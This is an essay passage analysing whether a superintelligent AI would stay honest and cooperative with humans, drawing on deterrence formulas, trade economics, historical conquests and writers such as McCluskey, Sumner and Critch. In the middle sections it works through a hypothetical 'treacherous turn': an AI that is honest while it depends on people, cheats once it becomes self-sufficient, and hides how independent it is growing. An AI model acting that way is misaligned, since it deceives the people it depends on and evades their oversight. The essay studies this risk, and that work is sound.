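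His most general objection is that a non-benevolent superintelligence might not last if it was too inflexible to respond to the evolutionary pressures that have made humans more benevolent. But much of that pressure came from other humans, who could retaliate, refuse to trade or join a rival group. A superintelligence without equals would face little of it. And even if such an AI did eventually fail, people might have to live under it for centuries first.

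### When an agent stops needing its partners

The last premise of the selection argument is that the unethical agent needs what others withhold. The formula for repeated dealings can test this if the cheat's outside option, *o*, replaces the punishment payoff. Honesty then pays when

*q* ≥ (1 − *d*)(*T* − *R*) / (*d*(*R* − *o*)).

As before, *q* is the chance of detection, *d* is the weight on the next round, the temptation *T* is 5 and the reward *R* is 3. In the table, *d* is 0.9. If the payoff from a single betrayal is above the value in the last column, the agent does better to cheat even if it is certain to be caught.

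| Outside option, points per round | Detection needed to deter cheating | Single payoff worth taking despite certain detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | More than 21 points |
| 2 | 22% | More than 12 points |
| 2.5 | 44% | More than 7.5 points |
| 2.8 | More than 100% | More than 4.8 points |

With an outside option of 2.8, an honest agent earns only 0.2 points a round more than an outcast. Losing that margin forever is equivalent to losing 1.8 points now, and one deception gains 2, so even certain detection would not deter it. The agent still earns more with partners than without them, but the difference is too small for the threat of losing them to keep it honest.

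Patience helps deter cheating, as Hall would expect. When *d* is 0.99, a 10 per cent chance of detection deters cheating even with an outside option of 2.8. But future cooperation is then worth only about 20 points, compared with 198 when the outside option is 1, so a single payoff of 23 points makes betrayal worthwhile.

A large gain from cheating can also improve an agent's outside option, which is how well it would do if others stopped cooperating with it. An AI that cheats a mining company out of its mine no longer has to buy that ore, so it has less reason to worry about what the company's friends will do. The agents most worth deterring are therefore likely to be tempted by gains that would make them hard to deter.

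Suppose an AI buys electricity, chips and repairs from people, and deals with them honestly because its outside option is 1. Over the years it builds its own power stations and factories. Its goals and its skill at calculating stay the same, but once its outside option passes about 2.78, its best policy is to cheat. Even if people had accurately recorded it keeping every promise for twenty years, that record would be a poor guide to what it would do next. Bostrom calls this kind of change a "treacherous turn".

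If the AI expects to become independent, it may have reason to cheat beforehand. Suppose it expects to need nobody after ten more rounds, and compares a single deception now with honesty until then. Being caught would lose it ten rounds of cooperation instead of an endless series, so partners would need a 17 per cent chance of detecting the deception to deter it, up from 11. With five rounds left they would need 27 per cent, and with two, 58. With one round left, even certain detection wouldn't deter it. Partners who knew this timetable would become cautious early, so the AI would also have a reason to hide how self-sufficient it was becoming.

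Hume also imagined the end of this process, where each person has every faculty needed to survive and reproduce alone. He thought such people would be as incapable of justice as of conversation. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton note in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence* that research on machine ethics has usually dealt with machines that are less capable than people and embedded in a human society, and that these assumptions need not always hold. Both held for the AI shopkeepers described earlier, which had suppliers to pay and customers to please, so their conduct is evidence about agents that would do poorly without cooperation.

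### What trade does for the weaker party

Hall expects trade to continue between very unequal partners because of the economic law of comparative advantage. In Hall's example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one widget or one doohickey in that time. You are better at making both, but you give up two widgets for every doohickey you make, while Joe gives up only one.

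1. You spend eight hours making 64 widgets, and Joe spends eight hours making 8 doohickeys.
2. You give Joe 12 widgets for his 8 doohickeys.
3. You now have 52 widgets and 8 doohickeys. Making these yourself would have taken six and a half hours for the widgets and two for the doohickeys, so trade has saved you half an hour.
4. Joe has 12 widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours to make, so he has saved four.

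Both sides gain, and Hall concludes that AIs will find it worthwhile to trade with us even if they become much more productive. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that Joe can live on what he earns. You would never pay more than two widgets for a doohickey, because you could make one yourself by giving up two widgets, so Joe can't earn more than 16 widgets a day. If food and rent cost him 20, he will starve even though the trade benefits you both.

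The stronger side's gain can also become too small to bother with. If you worked a thousand times faster and Joe didn't, the same exchange would save you less than two seconds, which is less time than you would spend greeting him.

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Horses could still do useful work, but tractors and lorries lowered the value of that work until it often didn't cover the cost of keeping a horse. People have advantages that horses lacked, such as savings, land and votes, but these protect them only if someone respects or enforces their rights.

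Suppose that you are an AI and that a copy of you could work at Joe's bench, making 64 widgets a day. Trading with Joe gains you only 4 widgets a day over the 48 widgets and 8 doohickeys you could make on your own in eight hours. If you took his bench, you would lose those 4 widgets and gain 64, so theft is profitable unless its costs, including any punishment, exceed 60 widgets a day.

But if a court protects Joe's ownership of the bench, he can become rich, because you would be willing to pay him nearly 60 widgets a day in rent, about five times what he made by working. But if Joe rents the bench from a landlord, he may lose it without anyone breaking a rule, because you can pay more than 16 widgets a day for it and he can't. So the AI's honesty would protect Joe well if he owned something valuable, but hardly at all if he lived by his labour.

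### Cooperation that leaves humans out

In *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* (2025), Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks it more than 90 per cent likely that entities who cooperate will dominate the world, partly because their ethical system is at least as advanced as ours. He is much less sure that they will cooperate with humans.

McCluskey was replying to the economist Scott Sumner, who sees a pattern of agents becoming more ethical as they become more intelligent and is cautiously optimistic that it will continue in AIs. He thinks the evidence for cooperation is strong because it shows up in fairly objective measures, such as national income and life expectancy. Evidence that people have widened their moral concern is harder to judge. We measure it by our current standards, so the change would look like progress even if people had only been following fashions.

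People have often cooperated closely with one another while treating outsiders terribly. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 Spaniards captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, who offered them a room full of gold for his freedom. His subjects delivered the treasure. The Spaniards set aside a fifth for their king and divided the rest by agreed shares, with a horseman getting about twice as much as a foot soldier. They then killed Atahualpa, who had no more gold to offer and might have raised an army. A weaker party's power to retaliate can be a reason to keep a promise to him, but it can also be a reason to kill him if the stronger party gets to act first.

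Hume gives the European conquest of the Americas as a real case in which people imagined themselves as masters over others, like the masters of the helpless creatures in his example. He says that the Europeans' superiority tempted them to throw off the restraints of humanity as well as those of justice, so the weak couldn't count on even gentle treatment.

Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles's *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007) suggests how kindness to insiders and hostility to outsiders could have evolved together. People in its simulations could be altruistic or selfish within their group, and tolerant or hostile towards other groups. Neither altruism nor hostility could spread by itself, because altruists lost out to their selfish neighbours and hostile people missed the benefits of peaceful dealings with outsiders. But hostility led to wars, and groups with many hostile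 altruists tended to win them, so the two traits could spread together. The simulations show that selection can favour self-sacrifice and aggression at the same time, though they can't establish that human altruism evolved this way. That is a reason to doubt that selection among AIs would make them kind in general.

The gap in ability between a farmer and her pigs is closer to the likely gap between a superintelligence and a person. *Quick pig based intuition pump on superintelligence* asks how humans already treat a less intelligent species. A pig farmer can be honest with her vet, her bank and the abattoir, and she has a reason to be, since cheating them would damage those relationships. She has no such reason to treat her pigs well, because they have nobody to complain to and nothing to withhold.

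McCluskey suggests looking at cats and chickens. He says most people seem to know about the ethical objections to factory farming but respond mainly to how much they would have to give up to change. It seems to him that people haven't treated animals better as they have become more intelligent, though there is a weak tendency to do so as they get richer. This counts against the competence argument. Someone who starts buying free-range eggs after a pay rise may be doing so because they have more money, not because they know more about hens.

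A follow-up, Bayesian Investor's *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025), adds that people are sometimes kind to animals to show other people that they are cooperative. Kindness to a dog does this better than kindness to an octopus, because dogs can show gratitude and the neighbours are more likely to notice. McCluskey sees no obvious reason for superintelligences to use such signals. They might not need them if they could inspect one another's goals directly.

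The follow-up also discusses Sumner's more surprising claim that an AI would probably have better ethics if its makers failed to align it with their values than if they succeeded. For example, an AI built by Nazis would feel more empathy for Jews if it escaped Nazi values than if it shared them. McCluskey finds this partly right, but thinks it probably depends on the AI noticing contradictions in the Nazis' moral system. An AI can also reject the Nazis' goals without adopting better ones, and might be interested in Jews and Nazis only as obstacles.

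Sumner's position also implies that psychopaths can't feel empathy because something is missing from their cognition. McCluskey replies that they can empathise but usually don't unless someone prompts them or it serves their goals, and he takes this as a clear reason not to expect moral concern to widen automatically. His source is an answer from an AI search engine, so the point needs better evidence. He accepts that uncertainty about moral progress should keep estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe below 90 per cent, but says that getting to 50 per cent or lower requires looking at the goals that training is likely to give AIs.

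Even if AIs include humans in their moral concern, they might restrict people's freedom. Parents put their children at the centre of their moral concern, yet McCluskey notes that they have increasingly restricted children's freedom to wander, like zookeepers who put safety ahead of happiness. He can easily imagine AIs treating adults the same way.

### Why the strong might hold back

In a reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (Econlib, 2016), the economist Bryan Caplan says that AI not being "automatically nice" is a flimsy reason to worry about it. He says no creature, group or species is automatically nice, including humanity. That is true, and people who aren't especially nice do manage to live together. But they usually do so under the condition Hume identified, where any of them can hurt the others and a few ordinary people acting together can overpower the strongest individual.

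Several AIs of similar strength might restore something like this balance. An AI of middling power might defend human property because it feared that the strongest AI would rob humans first and its weaker rivals next. Rivalry similarly protected Siam in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and France each preferred to keep an independent country between their colonies rather than share a border. Siam stayed independent, though it lost a lot of territory to both.

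Rivals have also reached agreements at a weaker side's expense. No African government took part when European governments met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to settle the rules for claiming African territory. AIs might make such bargains even more easily if they could verify one another's promises. The middling AI's fear also depends on not knowing where the robbery would stop. It would have less reason to object if all the AIs understood that only humans would be robbed. So rivalry gives people some protection, especially when at least one strong AI has a use for them or cares about them.

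Dependence on human workers could keep an AI cooperative for longer. Computers need electricity, cooling and replacement parts, and people build and repair most of the machinery that supplies them. While this lasts, an AI that turned on everyone would disrupt its own supplies and do badly, however clever it was. Robots that could do all this work might take decades to develop. But an AI might need only some thousands of engineers and technicians, and that would give it no reason to treat a retired bus driver well. It could also use threats to make the workers it needed cooperate. And whatever its goals were, it would have a reason to reduce its dependence as quickly as it could.

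Unequal parties often live side by side without either destroying the other. Liechtenstein has had no army since 1868. Ethiopian wolves hunt rodents among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the monkeys' young alone. People could wipe out many harmless species but have never had a reason to try. A very capable AI might likewise find that avoiding or ignoring people uses fewer resources than conflict.

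Such examples are easy to find partly because the parties in them, unlike the dodo, have survived. Being ignored is also safe only for those who have nothing the stronger party wants. Most of the animals that have lost their forests to farms lost them even though people never set out to harm them.

The most hopeful version of this reply relies on the resources in space. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. Even a very slight concern for us might then be enough to save us, though an AI with no concern for us would have no reason to leave us any light. An AI would also have to start on Earth, where we are using much of what it would need to leave, and a very slight concern might not be enough at that stage.

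An agent that seems to be the strongest might also hold back because it can't be sure that it is. It might still be in a test, or it might one day meet something stronger that disapproves of how it treated its makers. This possibility could deter it in the same way as a small chance of being caught. An AI that thought there was a 1 per cent chance of such a judge would refrain from a crime if the punishment were more than 100 times the gain. But it would have to believe that the judge cared about humans, rather than about something else it might be just as likely to offend against.

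In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Andrew Critch discusses a stranger version of this idea, in which the other parties are civilisations too far away to exchange any signal with us. He thinks such civilisations could still cooperate by constructing arguments about each other, using logic related to the proof that lets two FairBots cooperate. Suppose one values animal welfare and another values beautiful paperclips. If each can work out that the other would return the favour, the first might make paperclips and the second might give some animals happy lives, although neither would ever see the result.

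Critch thinks agreement on general norms matters more than individual trades. A civilisation would do best to produce what many others value, because many would then reward it, and civilisations could refuse to trade with any that broke the norms. He suggests the most widely accepted norms would concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's fence or a country's border, and would require consent before anyone crossed them. Norms like these would suit Hume's helpless creatures very well, because the strong would have to leave the weak alone unless invited, even if they neither loved nor needed them.

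But Critch strongly suspects that such norms are not compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically. He points out that humans often treat each other badly despite them. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai added that if civilisations often lose control of their AIs, many of the distant parties may themselves be AIs that escaped their makers' control. The prospect of being judged by such AIs might not do much to deter an AI from mistreating humans.
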